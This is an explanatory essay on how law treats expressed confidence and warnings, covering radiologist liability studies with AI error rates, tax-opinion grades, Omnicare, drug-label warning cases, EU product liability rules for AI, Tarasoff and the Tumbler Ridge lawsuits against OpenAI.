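Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". If they believe that, a radiologist who contradicts the AI looks reckless to them. Telling them the AI's error rate reminds them that it makes mistakes, and the researchers think this may make people more forgiving of human mistakes too.

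This fits the 50% figure well. People who hear only that the AI flagged the scan may take the flag as proof that the bleed was obvious. If they also know that half of such flags are false, they can see that a competent radiologist has to overrule the AI often and will occasionally be wrong.

The idea that the error rate reminded participants that the AI was imperfect fits the 1% figure less well, because that figure makes the AI look very reliable. A simpler explanation is that participants thought the bleed must have been hard to see if such a good system had missed it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it used only one value for each rate. If participants had read that 20% of the AI's negative results were wrong, they would have had a stronger reminder that it was imperfect, but its agreement with the radiologist would have been a weaker excuse for the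 radiologist's mistake.

The 50% figure may not have justified reducing the blame. The patient had symptoms of a stroke, and the scan was meant to rule out bleeding before doctors gave t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse. In the invented example, a flag raises the chance of a bleed from about 6% to 50%. A 50% chance is a strong reason to look again or ask a colleague before anyone gives the drug. A plaintiff's lawyer could make that argument to a real jury, so the figure might help the plaintiff in court even though it helped the defense in the experiment.

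### Reading the scan twice

The same team next asked whether the radiologist's working method matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says the results were published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read the scan alone first, then again with the AI's result, and still concluded there was no bleed.

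AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that participants found the radiologist at fault in 106 of 142 cases (75%) after a single reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after a double reading. Although the radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, participants gave the radiologist credit for the extra care, as a malpractice court would.

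The experiment changed two things at once, because the radiologist who read the scan twice was also the only one who began without the AI. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* acknowledges that the independent first opinion may be what reduced the blame. If so, having radiologists look twice after seeing the AI's answer would not reduce it. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein leaves each practice to decide whether the legal protection is worth the extra time that double reading takes.

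### From mock jurors to real ones

Researchers use vignettes partly because real verdicts are scarce. Most malpractice cases settle privately, and the rest can take years. Vignettes also allow random assignment, so researchers can attribute the difference between 73% and 49% to the disclosed error rate with some confidence. Real trials could not show that, because they differ in too many other ways.

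The percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose at trial. In the follow-up study, the researchers told participants the standard of care, but participants heard no expert witnesses or cross-examination. Real jurors would also have to discuss the case before reaching a verdict. Someone who reads a few paragraphs online has to guess whether an ordinary radiologist would have seen the bleed, while already knowing it was there.

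Real juries sometimes excuse a missed tumor. Carey's *Radiologists navigate perilous malpractice trends* describes the case of Vijendra Shenoy, who had a CT scan for jaw pain in 2017. The radiologist did not identify a lesion in the chest wall, the cancer went undetected for two years, and Shenoy died. A Pennsylvania jury found for the radiologist, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

The experiments may matter most for cases that never reach a jury. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the follow-up, told Penn State that the findings could help someone decide whether to settle. If lawyers expect jurors to punish a radiologist for overruling a correct AI, they will settle for more money, whether or not real jurors would have done that.

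### Who gains from disclosure

Radiologists have a reason to want an AI's error rates on the record. A radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI's flag looks much worse if the jury assumes the AI is nearly infallible. A hospital would therefore do well to get the figures from the developer before buying the system.

Without those figures, the radiologist may be safest agreeing with the AI. Baird told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree, because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests, a form of defensive medicine. An earlier experiment also suggests that agreeing is safer. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge physicians who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. According to Health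 Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, doctors who follow the AI are probably safer from liability than many think, even when it recommends a nonstandard treatment.

However, radiologists would not always want a tool's error rates disclosed. Both figures in the *NEJM AI* experiment favored the defense, but a radiologist who had accepted a false all-clear from a tool with a high false omission rate might prefer that the jury not hear that rate.

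Jurors would also need something to compare the figures with. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines using AI to clear mammograms without a radiologist. The AI would have cleared 223 women who had breast cancer, but radiologists had missed 82 of those cancers too. A juror who heard only the first number would overestimate the harm from using the AI.

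Both disclosed error rates describe the system as a whole, so they may not fit the scan in dispute. Suppose the AI in the invented example also gives each flag a confidence score. Of its 100 flags, 40 have high scores and 36 of those are right, while 60 have low scores and 14 of those are right. A radiologist who dismissed a high-scoring flag could truthfully tell the jury that half of the AI's flags are false, even though that patient had a 90% chance of a bleed. The plaintiff would need the score for that scan to rebut this.

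## Tax opinions: a profession that grades its confidence

American tax advisers also use a fixed scale of certainty, and theirs has legal consequences. When a client wants to claim a tax benefit that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) might reject, a lawyer or accountant may write a tax opinion, a letter that analyzes the facts and the law and then grades the client's chance of winning a dispute. The grade applies to that one claim, so it is a form of answer-level disclosure.

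### Where the grades come from

In *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion Standards*, the tax lawyer Robert Wood (2019) lists the percentages practitioners commonly attach to each grade. The table shows them alongside the official definitions.

| Grade | Wood's percentage | Definition in the regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Will | 90% or more | None |
| Should | About 60% or more | None |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Over 50% |
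| Substantial authority | About 40% | Supporting authorities are substantial relative to opposing ones |
| Reasonable basis | About 33% | More than "merely arguable" |
| Not frivolous | 10–20% | Not patently improper |

Only "more likely than not" has an official percentage. An adviser decides whether a position has substantial authority by weighing the statutes, rulings and court decisions on each side. Under the Treasury's current regulation, *Substantial understatement of income tax* (eCFR), a case with materially different facts counts for little, a bare conclusion counts for less than a reasoned one, and a private IRS ruling more than ten years old counts for very little. Two opposing positions can both have substantial authority.

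Smith writes in *Tax opinion confidence levels* that "should" has no direct source in the tax code or regulations. Both "should" and "will" come from professional practice, and Wood notes that advisers rarely write "will".

Practitioners disagree about the percentages for the weaker confidence levels. *Probability, Professionalism, and Protecting Taxpayers*, by the law professors Ventry and Borden (2014), puts a reasonable basis at 10–20% and "not frivolous" at 5–10%. Another article from Wood's firm, Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before*, puts a reasonable basis at 20–25%. A claim with a 15% chance of success therefore has a reasonable basis on Ventry and Borden's scale but is only "not frivolous" on Wood LLP's, and that difference can decide whether the client pays a penalty.

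Advisers must assign every grade as if the IRS will challenge the claim. They are not allowed to consider the chance that nobody will audit the return, even though the IRS never examines most returns.

### A disputed deduction

Section 6662 of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code imposes a 20% penalty on underpaid tax resulting from a "substantial understatement". For an individual, that means an understatement above $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is larger. Taxpayers avoid this penalty if their tax position had substantial authority, or if it had a reasonable basis and they disclosed it on the return.

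Section 6694 sets similar thresholds for the person who prepares the return. According to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, the preparer's penalty is $1,000 or half the income from the work, whichever is greater. It rises to $5,000 or 75% of that income if the preparer was willful or reckless.

Suppose a consultant pays $50,000 to settle a lawsuit and deducts it as a business expense, but the IRS says the dispute was personal. The deduction reduced the consultant's tax from $48,000 to $36,000, so if the consultant loses, the understatement is $12,000. That is substantial because it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax, which is $4,800. The consultant's penalty would be 20% of $12,000, or $2,400. An adviser who earned $3,000 for preparing the return could owe half of that, or $1,500.

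| Actual strength of the position | Not disclosed on the return | Disclosed on the return |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial authority or better | No penalty | No penalty |
| Reasonable basis | $2,400 for the consultant, $1,500 for the adviser | No penalty |
| Not frivolous | $2,400 for the consultant, $1,500 for the adviser | $2,400 for the consultant, $1,500 for the adviser |

In every case the consultant also owes the missing $12,000 with interest. The rules are stricter for tax shelters, where an individual needs both substantial authority and a reasonable belief that the position is more likely than not correct. Disclosing the position does not help.

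Which row of the table applies depends on how strong the position really was, because a professional's opinion does not count as an authority. If the adviser wrote "substantial authority" when there was only a reasonable basis, a consultant who did not disclose the deduction still falls in the middle row. The remaining defense is section 6664, which protects taxpayers who had reasonable cause and acted in good faith.

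Relying on an adviser can satisfy section 6664, but Wood explains that the advice must come before the taxpayer files, take account of all pertinent facts, and avoid unreasonable assumptions. An opinion that omits unfavorable facts and cases may be too favorable to rely on reasonably. Vagueness can also harm the client. *Ethical Problems for Tax Lawyers* explains that a taxpayer who needs a "more likely than not" belief can rely on an opinion that analyzes the facts and authorities and states its conclusion unambiguously. The client is therefore safest with an opinion that gives balanced reasons and a plain conclusion.

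Advisers also have to comply with Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who represent taxpayers before the IRS. They may not willfully, recklessly or through gross incompetence recommend a position that lacks a reasonable basis. They must tell clients which penalties are reasonably likely to apply and whether disclosing the position would avoid them. Violations can lead to fines, suspension or disbarment. But advisers do not guarantee their predictions, and Ventry and Borden argue that the rules mainly govern how advisers reach a grade. Malpractice law treats a doctor's diagnosis in much the same way.

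### Pressure for a stronger grade

For an ordinary deduction, a "should" opinion gives no more penalty protection than a "substantial authority" opinion. Wood writes that clients push for a "should" opinion anyway because it makes them feel safer and because investors or lenders may refuse to close a deal on anything weaker. Some clients cross out the worrying passages in a draft, and others go from firm to firm until someone gives them the grade they want.

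An adviser who wants to please the client can raise an opinion's grade by changing an assumption, for instance by assuming that two companies are unrelated. Circular 230 limits this by requiring reasonable assumptions, but advisers must still use some judgment. Wood accepts that one competent adviser may write "more likely than not" where another writes "should". A gap as wide as the one between "reasonable basis" and "will" suggests that one of them is mistaken about the facts or the law.

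Accurate grades can also mislead when a claim depends on more than one issue. Suppose the consultant must win on two issues to keep the deduction, and each has a 51% chance of success. If the issues are independent, the overall chance is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%. A tax adviser could truthfully grade each issue "more likely than not" even though the deduction would probably fail. An AI adviser would mislead users in the same way if it gave a confidence level for each step of an answer but not for the answer as a whole.

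It is also hard to tell whether tax advisers are well calibrated. Because the IRS examines so few returns, an adviser who writes a hundred "should" opinions may learn the outcome of only a handful. Radiologists, by contrast, can compare their reports with later scans and biopsies.

### The disclaimer on every email

In 2004 the Treasury issued detailed rules for "covered opinions", a category of written tax advice that it thought needed special care. These included many "reliance opinions", which concluded that a significant tax issue would more likely than not be resolved in the client's favor. A covered opinion had to set out the relevant facts, apply the law to them and state a conclusion.

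Written advice had to either meet the full requirements or carry a warning that the client could not use it to avoid penalties, according to *The End of Circular 230 Disclaimers* (2014) by the law firm Ivins, Phillips & Barker. Advisers could add the warning in seconds, while working out whether an email counted as a covered opinion could take hours.

Firms therefore put the warning on nearly everything, including messages that contained no tax advice. "People were just putting a disclaimer on everything," the tax lawyer Kathleen Ferrell said in Freda (2014), *New Principles Standard in Circular 230 Applauded as Covered Opinion Rules Die*. She added that the detailed rules had not improved the advice. The trade publication CPA Practice Advisor (2014) noted that a disclaimer on every message could lead recipients to ignore it. Because the warning was so common, it could not show clients which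 tax advice was doubtful.

The Treasury abolished the covered-opinion rules on June 12, 2014. It explained in the Federal Register's *Regulations Governing Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service* (2014) that the rules had increased the burden on advisers and clients without necessarily improving the advice. It estimated that ending the required disclosures alone would save at least $5.3 million, based on 100,000 practitioners spending an average of eight minutes each on them. That figure excluded the time advisers spent deciding whether the rules applied.

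Section 10.37 of Circular 230 now sets one standard for all written tax advice. Advisers must use reasonable assumptions, make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts, and relate the law to those facts, though they don't have to write all of this out every time. The Treasury expected the email disclaimer to disappear, but advisers may still describe any "reasonable and accurate limitations" of their advice. For example, an adviser could write "I have not seen the settlement agreement", which gives the client something to act on. Habits may have changed more slowly than the rule, since six months after the rule changed an accounting magazine ran a column titled *Can practitioners give up their email disclaimers?* (2014).

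The Treasury wanted better-reasoned advice, but it let advisers avoid the work by adding a one-sentence disclaimer. A rule for AI advisers that accepted either a reasoned statement of uncertainty or a general disclaimer would probably have the same result, because a developer can easily add the disclaimer to every answer. How much legal protection the disclaimer would give a chatbot's operator is a separate question.

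### Omnicare: what "we believe" implies

Tax advisers must do the work needed to support the confidence grade they give. An American case about company disclosures addresses what a speaker implies about such work by stating an opinion. Omnicare, the largest provider of pharmacy services to nursing home residents, filed a registration statement, as companies must before selling stock to the public. In it, Omnicare said it believed its contracts complied with federal and state law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the stock sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers untrue statements of fact and omissions that make a statement misleading. They did not have to prove intent to deceive.

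In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Kagan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. Someone who says "the coffee is hot" expresses certainty, while someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" admits they may be mistaken. An opinion counts as an untrue statement of fact only if the speaker does not hold it or if it includes a false factual claim, as in "I believe our TVs are the sharpest because we use a patented technology" when there is no patent.

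Justice Kagan rejected Omnicare's argument that sincerity was enough, because an opinion can also mislead through what it omits about its basis. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" understands that the company may be wrong, but expects it to have made a meaningful legal inquiry. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers told it the opposite, the sentence misleads even though the company believes it.

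The holding does not require a company to reveal every doubt, so a company could omit that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones. A court must also read the opinion in context, including any nearby hedges and disclaimers, such as Omnicare's warning to investors that authorities might interpret the laws differently. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Omnicare was liable. It sent the case back for the lower courts to consider, among other things, an allegation that a lawyer had warned the company that one contract carried "a heightened risk".

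In a footnote, Kagan added that precision strengthens the implied claim. Someone who says "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" seems to have investigated more carefully than someone who says they believe there are enough to meet demand. A person usually has to look up an exact figure or section number, so a listener reasonably takes the detail as evidence of research. But a language model can produce the same detail without looking anything up.

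Justice Scalia thought the majority read too much into ordinary opinions, but he agreed that an opinion implies a reasonable basis when it comes from an expert speaking as an expert or is given in a relationship of trust, such as between doctor and patient. He disagreed with the majority about who decides what is reasonable. He thought a client who hires a lawyer relies on the lawyer's own judgment of how much research to do, so a lawyer who honestly but wrongly thinks the research is adequate may have committed malpractice without misrepresenting anything.

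Scalia's test would be hard to apply to an AI adviser, because it depends on how much inquiry the speaker honestly considered enough. Under Kagan's test, a court compares the inquiry a reasonable listener would assume with the inquiry that took place. The operator's logs may show whether the system searched for current law or opened the user's documents.

*Omnicare* does not directly govern advice to clients or patients. A year after the decision, Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* (2016) described lower courts as still struggling to decide whether it applied even to securities fraud claims under a different statute. But Kagan drew on the older law of misrepresentation, including an English decision from 1884. Under that decision, when one side knows the facts better, its opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. The reasoning would fit a negligent misstatement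 claim by someone who trusted an AI adviser's confident answer.

Kagan wrote that speakers can avoid misleading people by disclosing the basis for an opinion or by making clear how tentative it is. An AI adviser could disclose its basis by saying, "I am answering from general knowledge and have not checked this year's rules."

### A fixed scale for AI advice

If AI tools shared a fixed vocabulary, in which "more likely than not" always meant 50–60%, users would not have to guess whether one tool's "probably" was stronger than another's. Wood observes that most clients look at an opinion's conclusion first and may skip the analysis, and chatbot users are probably no more likely to read it.

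The main objection is that a tax grade comes with reasoning that someone else can inspect, while a language model's "60%" may not. Another lawyer can read the cases behind a tax grade, disagree about their weight and lower the grade. In June 2026 the IRS office that enforces Circular 230 warned tax advisers that when an AI system's logic is opaque, "reliance may be unreasonable", according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* (2026).

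That is a good reason not to accept a bare percentage from an AI adviser, but it overstates how much of a human adviser's grade anyone can inspect. The reader of a tax opinion can check the argument, but moving from the argument to "about 60%" is largely a matter of judgment. When Ventry and Borden asked a veteran tax lawyer and scholar what advisers rely on most in gray areas, he patted his stomach and said it was all about the gut. An AI adviser can also cite its authorities, and a reviewer can check whether those cases exist and support the conclusion without knowing how the model reached it.

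An AI adviser's confidence grades are easier to test than a lawyer's. A developer can ask the system thousands of questions with known answers and count how often the answers it graded "more likely than not" were right. Too few tax positions reach a court for tax advisers to ever collect such a record. The test would be informative only if the model used each term consistently, and the results might not hold for questions unlike those in the test.

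A fixed scale is therefore worth adopting if the developer publishes what each grade means and how often answers with that grade are right, and if each answer states its basis. The answer to the consultant might read, "This is more likely than not deductible. I checked the statute and two court decisions, but I have not seen your settlement agreement."

The tax scale would need changes before anyone used it for medical advice. It grades the chance that one position is right, and for an ordinary deduction the cost of being wrong is a known sum of money. A patient told only that a mole "should" be benign would not learn that the alternative was melanoma. Under *Montgomery*, even an unlikely danger can be material, so a medical adviser would have to name the serious possibilities and grade each separately.

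## When a warning is owed before the harm is certain: drug labels and threats of violence

American law can require drug makers and therapists to give a warning while they are still unsure of the danger. Drug makers often know much less about a risk than the obstetrician in *Montgomery*, who knew roughly how likely shoulder dystocia was. They may know only that a few patients have suffered an unusual injury, and it may take years to show whether the drug caused it. A therapist whose patient talks of killing someone is also uncertain, since many people who make such threats never act on them.

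### How much evidence a drug warning needs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the labels of prescription drugs in the United States. These labels are long documents written mainly for doctors, and FDA regulations set a different standard of evidence for each part.

| Part of the label | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | Some basis to believe that the drug caused the event |
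| Warnings and precautions | Reasonable evidence of a causal association with a significant hazard |
| Contraindications (when not to use the drug) | A known hazard, not a theoretical possibility |

A drug's maker must add a warning once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a hazard, even without proof. In an invented example, 12 in every 100,000 people taking a bone drug suffer a rare fracture, compared with 2 in 100,000 people of the same age who do not take it. The drug may be to blame, but doctors prescribe it to people whose weak bones break more easily anyway. A trial to settle the question would need hundreds of thousands of patients. If the existing evidence is reasonable, the maker must add the warning without waiting for that trial.

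These standards concern how strong the evidence is that the drug causes the harm, not how likely a patient is to suffer it. "May cause liver damage" could mean that the drug is known to cause it in one user in 100,000, or that it is suspected of causing it in one user in ten. An AI adviser would do better to give both the strength of the evidence and the likelihood of harm: "Researchers are not sure that the drug causes this. If it does, it affects about one user in ten."

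### What makes a warning adequate

A drug maker can mention a danger and still lose a lawsuit over how it presented the warning. American courts consider whether the expected readers would understand it and whether its tone matches the seriousness of the risk.

In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), a woman had a stroke after taking birth control pills for about three years. The manufacturer's leaflets warned that the pill could cause fatal blood clots and that a clot could form in the brain, but did not use the word "stroke". She said she would not have taken the pill if they had. The highest court in Massachusetts restored the jury's verdict in her favor, even though the manufacturer had followed the FDA's labeling rules. The radiology reports that Berlin collected had the same fault, describing an abnormality accurately without mentioning cancer.

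A warning may also have to explain how to avoid the danger. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Diana Levine, a Vermont musician who went to a clinic with a migraine and nausea. A physician assistant injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan straight into her arm, a method called IV push. The drug causes gangrene if it reaches an artery, and surgeons had to amputate her hand and then her forearm. Wyeth's label already mentioned gangrene and amputation, but Levine argued that it should also have told clinicians to use a slow intravenous drip, which is much safer. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million, before a deduction for her earlier settlement with the clinic.

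Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label and that a state jury could not demand a different one. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three. Justice Stevens wrote that the manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times, and that FDA rules let it strengthen a warning based on new information without waiting for the agency's permission. New information includes a new analysis of old reports. Wyeth could have noticed that at least 20 people before Levine had suffered gangrene and an amputation after a Phenergan injection.

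### Merck and the warning the FDA turned down

*Wyeth* left drug makers a defense if they had clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. Merck relied on that defense when more than 500 people sued over Fosamax, its osteoporosis drug. They had taken the drug between 1999 and 2010 and suffered unusual thigh bone fractures.

Merck had asked the FDA in 2008 for permission to change the label in two places. The FDA let it list thigh-bone fractures among the adverse reactions but rejected its proposed warning about "stress fractures", saying that Merck's justification was inadequate. In 2010 the FDA concluded that the label needed a warning about thigh-bone fractures. It removed the term "stress fracture" from Merck's new draft because most doctors take it to mean a minor injury.

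The two sides therefore disagreed about why the FDA had rejected Merck's proposed warning. Merck thought the FDA had found the evidence too weak for any warning. The patients thought it had objected to Merck's wording, which made a broken thigh bone sound like a minor injury, and that it would have accepted a better draft.

In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge, not a jury, must decide whether the FDA would have rejected a warning. The manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA said it would not approve it. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts, where a trial judge ruled for Merck in 2022. In September 2024, a federal appeals court revived the patients' claims because the FDA's rejection letter was too ambiguous.

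Merck might have avoided much of this dispute by proposing a warning that named the serious fracture and said plainly how strong the evidence was. The term "stress fracture" understated how bad the injury would be, and accurately stating its probability could not have corrected that.

### The case against too many warnings

The FDA rejects some warnings because it thinks excessive warnings are dangerous too. They can frighten patients away from a useful drug and distract doctors from the risks that matter most.

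Drug labels are crowded. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) counted the side effects on 5,602 American labels and found an average of about 70 per label. Computerized warnings have a similar problem. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of the safety alerts that appear as doctors prescribe and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of those decisions were probably correct, since an alert may not apply to the patient. But a doctor who has dismissed many irrelevant alerts is likely to pay less attention to the next one.

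Lawsuits put more pressure on companies to add warnings than to remove them. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Wyeth*, objected that a jury sees the patient whom the drug injured and never sees the patients who benefited from it. A patient who stopped taking a heart drug after reading a list of 70 side effects, and then had a heart attack, would find it very hard to sue the company for listing the 69 that didn't matter. A company that fears lawsuits will therefore tend to warn of every possible risk. The FDA's standard of reasonable evidence counters this tendency because it also keeps speculative risks off the label.

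AI developers mostly lack such a check. No agency reviews the wording of a general-purpose chatbot's answers, so a developer can add as many cautions as its lawyers want. But a chatbot can also ask which other medicines the user takes and mention only the interactions that apply, instead of giving every reader the same 70 items. If it knows enough about the user, it can be more selective than any printed label and still meet the standard for warning of a serious danger.

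### When the doctor is no longer in between

Drug makers usually owe their warnings to doctors rather than patients. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker that adequately warns the prescribing doctor has met its duty to warn the patient, and the doctor must then explain the relevant risks. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on AI and misdiagnosis, gives two reasons for the doctrine. Doctors have the training to work out what a general warning means for a particular patient, and when courts developed the rule, drug makers had no practical way to give patients useful warnings directly.

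Courts make exceptions when no doctor performs that role. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a 39-year-old man caught polio from an oral vaccine given at a mass immunization clinic. The risk to adults was about one in a million. A federal appeals court held that Wyeth should have made sure people at the clinic were told of the risk, because no doctor was weighing it for each person. In *MacDonald*, the court required direct warnings about the pill partly because women largely chose it for themselves and might see the prescribing doctor only once a year.

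Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, apply this reasoning to chatbots. If the AI assists a clinician, for example by flagging drug interactions in the patient's record, the clinician can still act as the intermediary, and the developer may escape failure-to-warn claims. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, no clinician receives the warning, so the reason for protecting the developer disappears. Etkin and Joralemon think developers face real liability here, but consider it unsettled whether the legal theory would be negligence, strict product liability or something else. Plaintiffs have begun to bring failure-to-warn claims over chatbots' medical advice.

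Their main example is a question about whether a patient can take Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment, with the heart drug verapamil. ChatGPT answered confidently that the two do not interact, but Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which slows the body's breakdown of verapamil and can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. In the 2024 study that the question comes from, nearly three-quarters of the answers about drugs were incomplete or wrong. Because of its age, the figure is weak evidence about current models. Users' behavior may have changed less. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of its answers.

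A chatbot that gives prescribing advice is, like a drug, a product with its own dangers, and its developer may have to make a system-level disclosure that it often misses drug interactions. It also takes the doctor's place between the drug maker's label and the patient, who needs it to pass on the warning about ritonavir. The developer could give the first warning in full while the chatbot left out the second.

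The learned intermediary doctrine is also harder to apply to language models when a doctor is present. It assumes that the doctor understands the danger better than the patient and can judge the manufacturer's information. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that a language model can reverse the doctor's usual advantage by producing a fluent but invented chain of evidence, which a busy clinician is less able to detect than the developer. The doctor also cannot tell the patient about doubts the system never expressed. Developers who want the doctrine's protection should have to give doctors the means to judge each answer, such as its sources and the system's confidence in it.

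Etkin and Joralemon also see a new duty for doctors. They recommend asking patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice about medicines or symptoms, because existing checks cover the drugs a patient takes but can miss one the patient has stopped taking on a chatbot's advice. Asking takes a few seconds, but it helps only patients who see a doctor before they come to harm.

### The European Union's new product rules

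The European Union's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. This removes one of the obstacles that American claimants face. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. As in American product liability law, claimants do not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility for AI, cautions that the effect will depend partly on how each country puts the rules into national law.

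Under the Directive, courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including its instructions. According to the preamble, however, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers cannot exclude their liability by contract. A developer could not rely on "AI can make mistakes" to excuse a medical chatbot that regularly missed lethal drug interactions. If a developer refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, which could help a patient who needs the developer's error rates.

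Whether a false answer counts as a defect is less certain. According to the preamble, information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book, for example. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled similarly under the old directive in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

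A chatbot developer could argue that the chatbot's answers are information too. The claimant could reply, with good reason, that a medical chatbot is meant to give correct answers, so an error about verapamil is a malfunction of the software, whereas a newspaper works as intended even when its horseradish column is wrong. Courts have not yet decided the point.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as a penalty for a tax deduction that an AI adviser presented too confidently.

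### Tarasoff and the prediction of violence

A drug maker warns the people who use its product, or their doctors. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) concerned whether a therapist must protect a third party from a patient. As Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed to be in custody and notified the campus police. The police found him rational, made him promise to stay away from her and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her.

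The California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once the therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

The American Psychiatric Association and others had objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence. They argued that therapists who had to warn whenever a patient might be dangerous would betray the confidence of many harmless people, and that patients who feared exposure might stop talking about violent thoughts or avoid treatment.

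Justice Tobriner, writing for the majority, gave three replies. As in other malpractice cases, therapists had to show only the ordinary skill of their profession and were not liable merely for being wrong. Poddar's therapists had also predicted that he would kill, so the difficulty of prediction could not excuse their failure to warn. Finally, Tobriner considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims".

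The second reply is convincing, but it covers only therapists who have already concluded that the patient is dangerous. Justice Mosk agreed that Poddar's therapists could be liable because they had reached that conclusion, but he objected to holding therapists liable for failing to reach it. If psychiatrists have no reliable method of predicting violence, courts have no professional standard for deciding that one of them should have predicted it. Mosk thought the majority was entering "the wonderland of clairvoyance". Courts can compare a radiologist who missed a tumor with colleagues who would have seen it, but in 1976 therapists had no comparable skill in predicting violence.

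California's legislature largely took Mosk's side. In 1985 it passed a statute that makes a therapist liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. As Lior explains, a 2013 amendment renamed the duty to "warn and protect" as a duty to "protect". The legislature replaced a difficult forecast with two questions a court can answer from the record: whether the patient made a serious threat, and whether the therapist could tell whom it concerned. The drawback is that the statute imposes no liability if the patient never makes a threat, even if the therapist has good reason to fear that patient.

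Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to do so, and four that have recognized neither rule. In the 17 states, therapists can disclose a threat without fear of being sued for it, but they decide whether to disclose it.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says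 it discovered only after the shooting.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April. Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more on September 2. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators reviewed the flagged conversations, concluded that they "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that company leaders overruled them. The September plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and allege that the company was protecting its image.

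OpenAI denies this account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision and "completely untrue" that public relations played a role. The company had earlier said that the conversations did not meet its threshold for reporting to the police. Lior describes that threshold as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized to the town for not alerting the police, but his apology does not settle whether the company had a legal duty to alert them.

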